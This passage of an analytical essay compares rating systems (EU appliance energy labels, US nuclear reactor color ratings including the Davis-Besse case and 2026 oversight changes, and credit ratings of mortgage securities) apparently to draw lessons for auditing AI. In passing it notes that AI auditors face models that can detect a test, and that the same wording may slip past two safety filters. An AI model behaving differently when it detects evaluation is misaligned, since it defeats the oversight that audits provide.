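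Doganoglu and colleagues used real sales, rather than the hypothetical choices in that experiment, to estimate how much weight buyers gave to 15 years of electricity costs compared with the purchase price. Buyers in all four countries gave these costs too little weight, especially in France and Belgium, but the gap narrowed after the 2021 reset.

The reset seems to have saved only a little energy. After adjusting for size and other features, Doganoglu and colleagues found that the average consumption of refrigerators sold fell by 3.3 to 4.2 percent between March 2021 and December 2022, but they could not attribute the decline to the labels. So they simulated what would have happened if the new labels had arrived a month early, with the same products on sale. In the simulation, average consumption fell by 0.7 percent in France and 2.2 percent in Germany, with Belgium and Poland in between.

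In the same study, a simulated ban on refrigerators in classes F and G reduced consumption by 9.6 to 15.5 percent but raised prices by 6.4 to 9.4 percent. The comparison somewhat understates the label's effect, because the first simulation leaves out any improvements that manufacturers made to earn a better letter. Still, a label works only if buyers avoid the worst products, which a minimum standard removes from the market.

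### Products designed for the threshold

If buyers care about the letter, a manufacturer has good reason to make a product just efficient enough for the next class, and little reason to go further. Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, found this pattern in washing machines, with sales heavily concentrated around the class thresholds because both manufacturers and buyers had responded to the label. A new group of machines also appeared at the threshold of the highest class. Kesselring found no evidence that buyers paid extra for the better letter.

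This is not gaming if the machines really are more efficient. But the thresholds determine where manufacturers put their effort, so a badly placed threshold can waste it. Lowering a dishwasher's index from 44.1 to 43.9 improves its letter grade, while a much larger reduction from 43.9 to 38.0 leaves the grade unchanged.

Some refrigerators, however, were less efficient than their labels indicated. *Cold case*, a study by the economist Timo Goeschl, compares the efficiency that manufacturers declared for 212 refrigerators and freezers with results from independent tests. Only the declared values bunched at the class boundaries. For the average model, the declared value understated energy consumption by at least 13 percent, and the understatements clustered at the boundaries. Goeschl attributes well over half of the discrepancy to systematic factors rather than random error. Makofske found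 a similar pattern among restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles, but the refrigerator manufacturers were scoring their own products.

### Testing an empty vacuum cleaner

From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry an energy label based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless models, challenged the rules in court. It argued that a vacuum cleaner loses suction and uses more energy as it fills with dust, so the test misled buyers and gave manufacturers no reason to fix the problem. Dyson also had a commercial interest, since it believed the test favored its competitors' bagged machines.

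The General Court of the European Union (2015) dismissed the case. The Commission had argued that different laboratories could reproduce results only from tests with an empty container, while Dyson maintained that laboratories had already shown tests with dust to be reproducible. In 2017 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned most of the ruling. It held that the law entitled buyers to information about energy consumption during use, so the test had to come as close as possible to real conditions, with some dust in the container, while remaining scientifically valid.

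The case then went back to the lower court, the General Court of the European Union. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test. It did not decide whether a reliable test with dust existed, but noted that if none did, the Commission could have proposed a change to the law. Dyson later lost a claim for damages and announced that it would appeal.

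The dispute shows that a test can be reproducible without being representative. Even if laboratories had measured more precisely, repeated the test and all agreed on a vacuum cleaner's grade, the grade would still have reflected how the machine performed with no dust in it.

Vacuum cleaners were not the only example. The European Court of Auditors cites a 2017 study of a small sample of appliances, which found that official tests often differed from normal use:

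| Appliance | Official test | Energy use under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | Doors closed, no food inside | Up to 47% higher when the door was opened every 12 hours |
| Dishwasher | Eco program, which people use 18% of the time | 6% to 73% higher on other programs |
| Television | A video clip from 2007 | From 6% lower to 47% higher with a different clip |

An unrepresentative test may still rank products correctly if real use raises every product's consumption by the same proportion. The wide ranges for dishwashers and televisions suggest that the proportion varies.

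Manufacturers can also design a product to detect a fixed test and behave differently during it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019), which covers refrigerators, calls for a ban on products that automatically alter their performance under test conditions. AI auditors have a similar problem with models that can detect a test.

### Who checks the label

Manufacturers are responsible for the accuracy of their labels, and no independent body has to test a product before it goes on sale. National authorities check some products afterwards but do few laboratory tests, which the European Commission considers the only way to verify an energy class. The European Court of Auditors found that the French authority checked the class of fewer than 10 products a year in a laboratory, while Sweden tested about 70. A test can cost thousands of euros, and authorities must test three units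 to confirm a suspected violation.

The Commission estimated in 2019 that 10 to 25 percent of products on the market broke the labeling or design rules, and that this reduced the policy's energy savings by about 10 percent. It could not break these figures down for the auditors. More checks would probably pay for themselves. The auditors cite an estimate by a group of national authorities that each euro spent on checks saves €13 through better energy efficiency.

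Authorities from 20 EU countries and Turkey tested more products in a joint campaign between 2019 and 2024, and PROSAFE's *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024) gives the results. When a product failed its first test, the authorities could test three more units of the same model.

| Product | Models tested | Failed the first test | Failures confirmed by further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 47 | 12 (26%) | 1 of 6 |
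| Tumble dryers | 30 | 12 (40%) | 3 of 3 |
| Water heaters and tanks | 26 | 14 (54%) | 6 of 8 |
| Home ventilation units | 30 | 17 (57%) | 2 of 2 |
| Light sources | 80 | 62 (78%) | None reported |
| Room heaters | 52 | 26 (50%) | 1 of 1 |

These rates do not apply to the whole market, because inspectors chose suspicious products. A failure did not always mean that the letter was wrong. All 30 tumble dryers met the energy efficiency requirements, and the 12 that failed did so on other measures, such as how much moisture they left in the laundry. Five of the six air conditioner models that got further tests were cleared, which shows the risk of relying on a single test.

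Many shoppers never saw a correct label. Inspectors checked 95 online shops that sold air conditioners, and every one broke the labeling rules. After the authorities intervened, 55 of them improved. The 13 fines for air conditioners and fans totaled €46,600, and the largest was €8,000. For a large manufacturer or retailer, a fine of that size is unlikely to outweigh the extra sales from a better grade.

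### Several grades for one phone

In June 2025 the EU introduced a label for smartphones and tablets that covers much more than energy. The European Commission's *Smartphones and tablets* lists what it shows:

- an energy efficiency class from A to G
- how long the battery lasts on one charge, in hours and minutes
- how many charging cycles the battery can endure
- a class for how well the device survives repeated falls
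- a repairability class
- a rating for protection against dust and water

*Energy labels are helping smartphone users choose well*, from Ireland's energy authority SEAI, cites research finding that buyers consistently rank longevity and reliability among their main concerns. Buyers would learn little about either from an energy grade alone.

The label does not combine these results into an overall grade, so a phone's high efficiency can't hide that it is hard to repair, and a buyer who often drops phones can look at the fall rating first. Each result still depends on its test. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define battery life on one charge by a set test scenario, so someone who plays games all day should expect shorter battery life.

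A label with more information is also harder to understand. The European Court of Auditors cites a 2016 German study in which fewer than a third of respondents understood everything on the label for heating systems. The Commission had adopted that label without testing it on consumers. It did test the labels it adopted in 2019, and national experts used the results to propose simpler designs.

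## Color ratings of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, uses green, white, yellow and red to indicate how much a fault has raised the chance of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. Such accidents are rare, whereas restaurant grades and energy labels mainly describe everyday performance. The NRC introduced the colors in April 2000 as part of its Reactor Oversight Process. King (2026) writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective.

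### From a fault to a color

The NRC stations inspectors permanently at every operating plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. They cover seven areas, including events that could start an accident, systems that would limit one, emergency planning and security. The NRC also assigns colors to performance indicators that operators report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

When inspectors notice a problem, they first decide whether it is a performance deficiency. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the two conditions: the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard, and it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If a pump breaks for a reason nobody could have anticipated, the NRC may investigate but doesn't give the failure a color, so the colors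 rate the operator's lapses rather than the plant's total risk.

Inspectors then classify each deficiency as minor or "more than minor". The operator must correct both kinds, but only the second kind becomes a finding with a color. Most findings are rated green after a short list of questions. For the rest, analysts estimate how much the deficiency increased the yearly probability of core damage. The descriptions in the last column come from *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025).

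| Color | Increase in the yearly probability of core damage | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

The estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every 50 years on average, a yearly probability of 0.02. It has two backup diesel generators, each with a 5 percent chance of failing when needed. If both fail, the operators have a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time to protect the core. The yearly probability of core damage from this sequence is:

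0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

Inspectors then discover that, because of poor maintenance, one generator could not have started at any time in the past 30 days. With only the other generator available, the yearly probability was:

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 100 in a million

The fault added 95 in a million, but for only 30 days of the year:

95 in a million × (30 ÷ 365) = about 8 in a million

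That makes the finding white. If the generator had been out of order for 3 days, the increase would have been about 0.8 in a million, which is green. After 60 days it would have been about 16 in a million, which is yellow.

The color also depends on the model's assumptions. If the assumed chance of operators failing to restore power were 20 percent, the 30-day fault would be yellow. The probability of human error is hard to estimate to within a factor of two, so a finding near a threshold can change color because of a judgment that the public never sees.

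Core damage is too rare for the NRC to check its colors by counting accidents, but it can count the failures that would lead to one. Decades of records from around a hundred reactors show how often plants lose grid power and generators fail to start. The NRC also tracks precursors, events or equipment failures that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage. These records let the NRC rate tail risk directly, which is much harder to do for dangerous AI capabilities.

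Because the core-damage scale doesn't suit every area, the NRC uses other criteria for security, emergency planning and radiation protection. Inspections in these three areas produced 35 percent of the 84 findings above green that Gavrilas counted from 2015 to 2024. A white finding about a guard post calls for a similar response to one about a generator, but the two don't represent the same measured risk.

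### What each color triggers

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to a plant's colors. Each plant belongs in one of five columns, and the further right it is, the more closely the NRC inspects it. Until 2026, the rules were as follows.

| Column | What put a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Routine "baseline" inspections |
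| 2 | One or two whites in the same broad area, such as reactor safety | An extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| 3 | One yellow, or three whites in the same area | A larger inspection, which also asks whether poor safety culture contributed |
| 4 | One red, or several yellows | A still broader inspection and a review by senior managers |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

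The matrix grades a plant mostly by its worst result, whereas some restaurants are graded on total points. No number of green findings can offset a red one. The old rule on three white findings added a check for plants with several moderate problems.

Tying colors to action also makes them easier to understand. Few people have a sense of what a probability of 8 in a million means, but anyone can see that the NRC sent an extra inspection team. However, it also gives operators more reason to dispute a color, especially since they pay for inspectors' time.

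The NRC very rarely orders a plant to shut down. In its first 28 years, it issued only one such order to an operating plant, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, received only green ratings from the start of the new system until March 2002. That month its owner, FirstEnergy, found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Congress asked its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to find out why the NRC had missed it.

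GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes how close the plant came to an accident. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes that passed through the lid, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

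The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and inspectors knew of several signs:

- Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen from about 0.06 gallons per minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999.
- The building's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers had to clear boric acid from them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
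- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. They clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002, and they contained rust particles.
- A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

The leakage never reached the NRC's limit of 1 gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak behind the hole released 0.025 gallons per minute. The inspectors did not know what the acid and rust could mean and assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with them. The risk model can evaluate only the deficiencies that inspectors enter, so the plant stayed green.

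The new oversight process also made the signs harder for others to notice. Before 2000, inspectors had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust in their reports, though the NRC dismissed the clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel". From 2000, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, and they no longer discussed these problems in their reports. A specialist elsewhere in the agency who might have recognized the pattern was therefore less likely to learn about it.

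In this case the false reassurance affected the regulator as well as the public. The NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer since before it introduced color ratings, and it gave plants with good reputations much less attention in its assessment meetings. The regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants that had known problems.

The NRC had one more chance to find the damage early. In 2001, after another plant discovered serious cracks, the agency asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, and they agreed on mid-February. The NRC relied partly on a probabilistic estimate of the risk of waiting. Experts hired by GAO found that the estimate was too low and that the NRC had not analyzed its uncertainty, which they thought was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.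 Even this estimate was above the level of risk that the NRC generally accepted.

### What the NRC changed after 2002

GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified and prevented the corrosion, but that its oversight had not given it accurate information about the plant. The NRC responded by requiring more thorough examinations of reactor lids, training inspectors to recognize boric acid damage, and revising its guidance on how operators resolve problems. It let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, after a shutdown and repairs that had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The company had to commission annual independent assessments of its safety culture for five years.

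These measures made another hole of this kind unlikely, but GAO warned that a different problem could go unnoticed in the same way. It recommended that the NRC develop a method for detecting early signs of decline and specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations, arguing that it already had enough guidance on shutdowns and that looking for early signs would involve it in managing the plants.

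The NRC did make some effort to look for early signs. Following an instruction from its commissioners in August 2004, NRC staff developed a program to look for a common cause behind several findings, such as poor human performance, even if each finding is green. Gavrilas cites a 2020 NRC review that found that plants with enough findings of the same kind were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within a year. This is a reason to keep recording minor lapses, since they can help predict larger ones.

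### Changes to the matrix in 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight process and "reduce unnecessary burdens". The NRC's five commissioners then approved the biggest changes to the process since it began.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the first decision, from January 2026. A white finding that the operator identifies itself no longer counts in the Action Matrix, although the NRC still checks the repair. White findings also no longer add up to move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3, however many it has.

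The first change rewards operators for looking for their own faults. Gavrilas, who then led the NRC's staff, estimated that about 20 percent of the white findings from 2015 to 2024 would have qualified. Gavrilas acknowledged the objection that a plant could get steadily worse without changing columns, as long as its operator reported the faults first.

The second change was more controversial. Gavrilas argued that each white finding should get its own response, and noted that no plant had reached Column 3 through whites alone since 2015. Crowell voted against the change, and said in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that this same fact might mean the old rule was working as intended. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano’s comments on SECY-25-0045*, called the change premature because the agency was about to revise other parts of the process. The record can't settle the disagreement,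 because the prospect of Column 3 may have kept plants from getting a third white.

The new rule can miss differences between plants on the core-damage scale. A plant with three white findings of 9 in a million each has a total of 27 in a million, which would be yellow if it came from a single fault. A plant with three findings of 1 in a million each has a total of only 3 in a million, which is still white. Both plants would be in Column 3 under the old rule and Column 2 under the new one. Adding the estimated increases would distinguish between them, at least roughly, though faults that occur at the same time can be more dangerous together than their sum suggests.

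### A higher bar for green and fewer inspections

In March 2026 the commissioners raised the threshold for a green finding. Under the criteria King proposed, a deficiency generally must have had an "actual impact" to be more than minor, such as causing an unplanned shutdown or leaving safety equipment unable to do its job. A problem that could have caused a shutdown later is minor.

The difference between a green finding and a minor deficiency can be small. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a deficiency in a system that would limit an accident. If the system stayed in working order only because of repairs or other compensating measures, the finding is green. If it stayed in working order without them, the deficiency is minor. The new criteria took effect on May 18, 2026.

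King's plan and related changes will also cut baseline inspections at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. One of the smaller cuts is to time spent on boric acid corrosion, the problem that inspectors failed to recognize at Davis-Besse.

According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners changed parts of the plan. They kept a team inspection of how well operators find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They also cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. These had averaged 280 hours a year. King recommended a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners chose to hold it every three years, or about 58 hours a year.

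### The regulator's reasons

The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. According to King, the number of precursors per year has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years of the process. The average number of findings above green per year was about 70 percent lower after 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed its security thresholds but largely because operators had modified their plants to reduce risk.

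Inspectors had also applied the old screening criteria inconsistently. The NRC's regions recorded very different numbers of green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but new inspectors have since joined without that training. Restaurant inspectors are also inconsistent. A test based on what happened leaves inspectors less room to disagree than one based on what might have happened.

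Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in 2026, also doubts that the process should try to predict decline. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Nieh (2025) wrote that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program" and that he was confident resident inspectors would notice a plant getting worse.

The safety trends are good evidence that plants have improved, but weaker evidence that they will stay safe with much less inspection, because the improvement took place under the old regime. King acknowledged that the trends could not be used to calculate exactly how many inspection hours are necessary, and listed missed hidden faults and later detection of decline among the plan's drawbacks. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* also called it somewhat misleading to imply that hours had stayed about the same. They had peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and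 2012 and had already come down considerably.

### The critics' case

Crowell's main concern was that an unknown share of deficiencies would be left out of inspection reports and recorded only in the operator's own repair-tracking system. The NRC would then depend more on operators to recognize which small problems matter. Crowell cited a dissenting staff view, which warned that problems could go unaddressed until they became serious. The official who signed for Region III, the office that oversaw Davis-Besse, refused to concur with the proposal.

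Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, explained why a green engineering finding can be valuable. Engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find has not yet caused harm. Their work matters only in a very unlikely emergency, when the equipment has to function. Marzano worried that the combined changes "may turn a proactive process into a reactive one".

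This is a strong objection to the "actual impact" test. The test works for faults that often cause visible trouble, because inspectors soon see their effects. But before a rare, severe accident, near misses are often the only evidence available. Most of the warning signs at Davis-Besse involved no failure of a major safety system, and inspectors left them out of their reports even under the lower reporting threshold that applied in 2000.

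Still, both commissioners voted for the new screening criteria. Crowell agreed that the old threshold had caused trouble from the beginning, and Marzano thought oversight would not have to suffer if operators actually fixed the problems. They wanted other safeguards to remain, including the annual engineering inspection, which the final decision did not keep. Marzano also asked for public inspection reports to identify the operator's records of minor violations, so that later inspectors could check the repairs.

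The NRC plans to review the effects of the changes by December 2028 and could restore some inspections if safety declines. But a decline will be harder to detect with fewer inspections and a higher threshold for findings.

### Why the counts are no longer comparable

The number of green findings will probably fall after May 2026 even if nothing changes at the plants. Suppose a plant had ten green findings in 2025 and has four in 2027. Its operator may have improved, inspectors may have spent too little time there to find the other six, or those six may count as minor under the new criteria. Readers can't tell which from the count alone. The NRC's colors also look the same as before, whereas the EU dropped the plus signs when it reset its energy labels, so shoppers could see that the scale had changed.

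Counts of findings above green have also changed meaning. In August 2026 the NRC (2026) removed two of the grounds for rating a radiation finding above green, including a substantial potential for overexposure. Action Matrix columns are not comparable over time either, because white findings that operators identify no longer move a plant to a column further right.

The older figures also had problems, because the NRC revised its examples of minor issues in 2019 and the pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* that the agency rated itself red on completion of its baseline inspections in 2025 because of a government shutdown late in the year.

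Precursors and unplanned shutdowns are better measures for comparing years, because their definitions depend much less on an inspector's judgment. But they are too rare to be of much use in judging a single plant. The NRC could make its findings more comparable by screening a sample of deficiencies under both sets of criteria and publishing the two results.

For 2025, the last year before the revisions, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in the top category, Column 1. The other five were in Column 2: Hope Creek, South Texas Project 2, Summer and both Watts Bar reactors (Davies, 2026). The 90 in Column 1 are from a total that included Palisades in Michigan, which had regained operational status but not yet restarted. For 2024, 85 of 94 reactors were in Column 1 (NRC, 2025).

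About 95 percent of reactors are in the top category, so the scale does little to distinguish among them. That matters less to the NRC than it would to a diner choosing a restaurant, because the agency mainly needs to know which plants require extra inspections. People who live near a top-rated reactor learn only that the NRC has found no serious lapse there, which was also true of Davis-Besse at the start of 2002.

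## Credit ratings of mortgage securities

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay a bond. The three largest, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, use letters that run from AAA down to C or D. In the 2000s they gave AAA ratings to tens of thousands of securities built from American home loans, and when house prices fell they downgraded most of the recent ones. Like the NRC's colors for core damage, AAA is a claim about a rare event, but here the event happened on a large scale.

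### What AAA claims

Some ratings reflect the probability of default, which is the chance that investors will not receive a payment they are owed. Others reflect the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of their money investors would lose in a default. If a bond has a 2 percent chance of default and investors would lose half their money, the expected loss is 1 percent.

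Fitch matched its letters to default rates using the history of corporate bonds. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, reproduce the figures, including these:

| Rating | Chance of default over ten years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| A | 1.85% | 0.19% |
| BBB | 3.74% | 0.38% |
| BB | 13.53% | 1.45% |
| B | 27.67% | 3.24% |
| CCC | 48.52% | 6.64% |

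Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade, and traders call the rest junk. An investor with 100 AAA bonds would expect one default in 50 years. Defaults are too rare at that rate for anyone to check the rating on a new kind of security by waiting for them, so the agency has to rely on a model.

### One hundred loans

To build a mortgage security, a bank pools many home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into layers, called tranches. The bottom layer absorbs the first losses and pays the most interest, while the top layer loses money only after the layers below it have lost everything. The top layer can therefore be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

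Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans. Each has a 5 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and a loan that defaults repays nothing. The lower layers cover the first 15 defaults, so the top layer, which makes up 85 percent of the pool, loses money only if 16 or more loans default. If the defaults are independent of each other, the chance of that is:

Sum over k from 16 to 100 of C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) = about 0.000037, or 1 in 27,000

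Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k loans default. The result is well below the 0.02 percent a year that Fitch associated with AAA.

But borrowers often default for a shared reason, such as a recession or a fall in house prices. Suppose the default rate is 20 percent in one year out of ten and about 3.3 percent in the other years, so that the average is still 5 percent. In a bad year, the chance of 16 or more defaults is about 87 percent, so the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.87, or about 9 percent.

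| | Independent defaults | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the top layer loses money | 0.004% | 9% |
| Rating implied by Fitch's yearly figures | AAA | Below CCC |

The loans look the same on average in both columns, and a reader who sees only the letter can't tell which assumption the agency made. The choice was also worth a lot of money to the bank. If the agency assumed one bad year in ten, the lower layers would have to cover the first 32 defaults for the top layer to earn AAA, and the top layer would shrink from 85 to 68 percent of the pool.

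The size of the losses is less alarming. About 20 loans default in a typical bad year, five more than the lower layers cover, so the top layer loses about 6 percent of its value. The expected loss, averaged over good and bad years, is about 0.6 percent. That is still far too high for a AAA rating, but most investors would get nearly all their money back.

AI auditors face a similar problem when a system has several safeguards. If two filters each miss 5 percent of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of those requests will get past both. If the same wording gets past both filters, the figure could be as high as 5 percent.

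### Layers made from other layers

The agencies' models allowed for some correlation between defaults, but lending to subprime borrowers (those with poor credit) had grown so recently that there was little history from which to estimate that correlation. Banks then made the ratings even more sensitive to this estimate.

The middle and lower layers, many of them rated BBB, were hard to sell. Banks bought them from many deals, pooled them and divided the pool into new layers, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. *The CDO Machine*, part of the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, quotes a banker on the purpose: "we created the investor." The agencies rated most of each CDO AAA because they believed that if one BBB layer failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

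Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and then built a second security from the pools' middle layers. When they raised the chance of default to 10 percent, the top layers of the original pools lost only 0.01 percent of their expected payoff. The middle layer of the second security, which was rated AAA under the first assumption, lost half of its expected payoff and fell below the lowest grade on the rating scale.

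The pools contained loans from the same regions and years. In the models, good loans in one part of the country made up for losses in another. But subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country, and the BBB layers failed together.

Coval and colleagues point out that a rating, even one based on an accurate probability of default, does not show in what circumstances a default is likely. A bond that defaults only after a hurricane and a CDO layer that defaults only in a deep recession could have the same rating. But the CDO layer would default when its owner's other investments were also losing value, so buyers should have demanded more interest for holding it.

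### How the AAA securities fared

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave AAA ratings to more than 42,000 mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Only a handful of American companies had the same rating. In 2006, Moody's gave AAA ratings to more than 30 mortgage securities every working day, worth $869 billion in total, and it later downgraded 83 percent of the securities it had rated AAA that year.

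CDOs did even worse. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of the 30 CDO layers that the bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 had fallen from AAA to junk by the following summer. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes eight mortgage CDOs from a smaller firm, Maxim Group. Two of these CDOs missed interest payments, including some on bonds originally rated AAA, and all the bonds from the other six became junk.

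A security can be downgraded without losing money, however. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, collected payment data on mortgage securities that banks issued up to 2008 without government backing. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost only 2.3 percent on average. Many of the top layers were therefore like the one in the loan example, where losses were far more likely than the rating implied but usually small.

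This is good evidence that the original AAA securities were not worthless, but it doesn't show that their rating was accurate. At Fitch's default rate for AAA bonds, the average loss over ten years would be at most 0.19 percent, even if investors recovered nothing after a default. The actual average loss was about 12 times as high. That average also includes securities from before the worst lending and excludes the CDOs.

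The downgrades themselves caused harm because many rules depended on letter grades. Banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones, and some investors could buy only highly rated bonds. A 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that the mass downgrades of July 2007 set off the collapse of the market for mortgage securities.

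### Issuers paid for the ratings

Under the issuer-pays model, the company or bank that sells a bond chooses the rating agency and pays its fee. According to a chairman's statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. By 2006, Moody's earned more from rating these securities than from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. A few large banks supplied much of the work, so an agency that lost one of them could lose many deals.

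Banks could also design a security to fit the grade. A company has to improve its finances to get a better rating, but a bank could change the size of a layer until the model returned AAA. The agencies made this easier by offering their rating software to the market, and Fitch put a spreadsheet version of its model online. Wing Chau, a CDO manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the job was to create structures that agencies would approve and investors would buy. Washing machine manufacturers also aim for a threshold, but their machines do use less electricity, whereas a CDO that only just earns a AAA is safe only if the model is right.

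An issuer can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary rating and publishing only the best one. This inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly giving a weak security a AAA, and their mistakes are independent. An issuer who asks all three has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one AAA.

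The evidence for rating shopping is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that agencies were more likely to downgrade layers with only one rating, as one would expect if the issuer had hidden worse opinions. But more than 80 percent of layers had two or three ratings, so shopping can't explain most of the failures. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite among CDOs, where AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

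For CDOs, Griffin and colleagues offer a better explanation, which they call catering. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency raised its own ratings above what its model supported. A second rating therefore gave investors little protection, even though they had paid extra for securities with two ratings.

Some analysts knew that their ratings were weak. Coval and colleagues quote an internal message that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found in 2008. In it, an analyst worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

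The conflict of interest was not the only cause of the failure, since Moody's acknowledged that a software bug had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. Agencies had rated corporate bonds under the same payment model for decades without a comparable failure, and in 2005 a committee of central banks concluded that agencies' concern for their reputations would also keep the conflict under control for complex securities. The payment model probably did the most damage where the assumptions behind a rating were hard to check and a small change in them was worth a lot to the customer.

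### The agencies' defense

The agencies have long described ratings as opinions, and S&P's disclaimer told users not to rely on them for investment decisions. An honest opinion can be wrong, so a failed rating doesn't prove misconduct. But the agencies knew that banks and investors had to use their ratings to comply with regulations, and they charged issuers for access to those buyers. A disclaimer is little use to a pension fund whose rules require a AAA rating, because the fund has to rely on the rating anyway.

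They also stress that ratings only rank securities by risk and do not guarantee a particular default rate. The ranking held within each mortgage deal, but only because the top layer always loses money last. It failed across different kinds of securities, where a AAA mortgage security turned out to be much riskier than a AAA corporate bond. Issuers had wanted both on the same scale so that buyers would treat them alike.

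The agencies had a better argument in their long record on corporate bonds. Companies often fail for reasons of their own, so an error in one rating has little effect on the others, and the agencies could use decades of defaults to correct their methods. Their record on mortgage securities also looked excellent. According to the Senate report, S&P calculated in September 2007 that only 0.04 percent of the mortgage securities it had originally rated AAA had ever defaulted. But most of that record came from years of rising house prices, and the newest securities had been given little time to default.

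Fitch's model depended heavily on rising house prices. According to Coval and colleagues, an investment firm asked Fitch about the model's assumptions on a call in March 2007. Fitch replied that the model assumed house prices would rise by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. It said the model would break down completely if prices instead fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period, and that a 2 percent decline might affect even securities rated AA or AAA.

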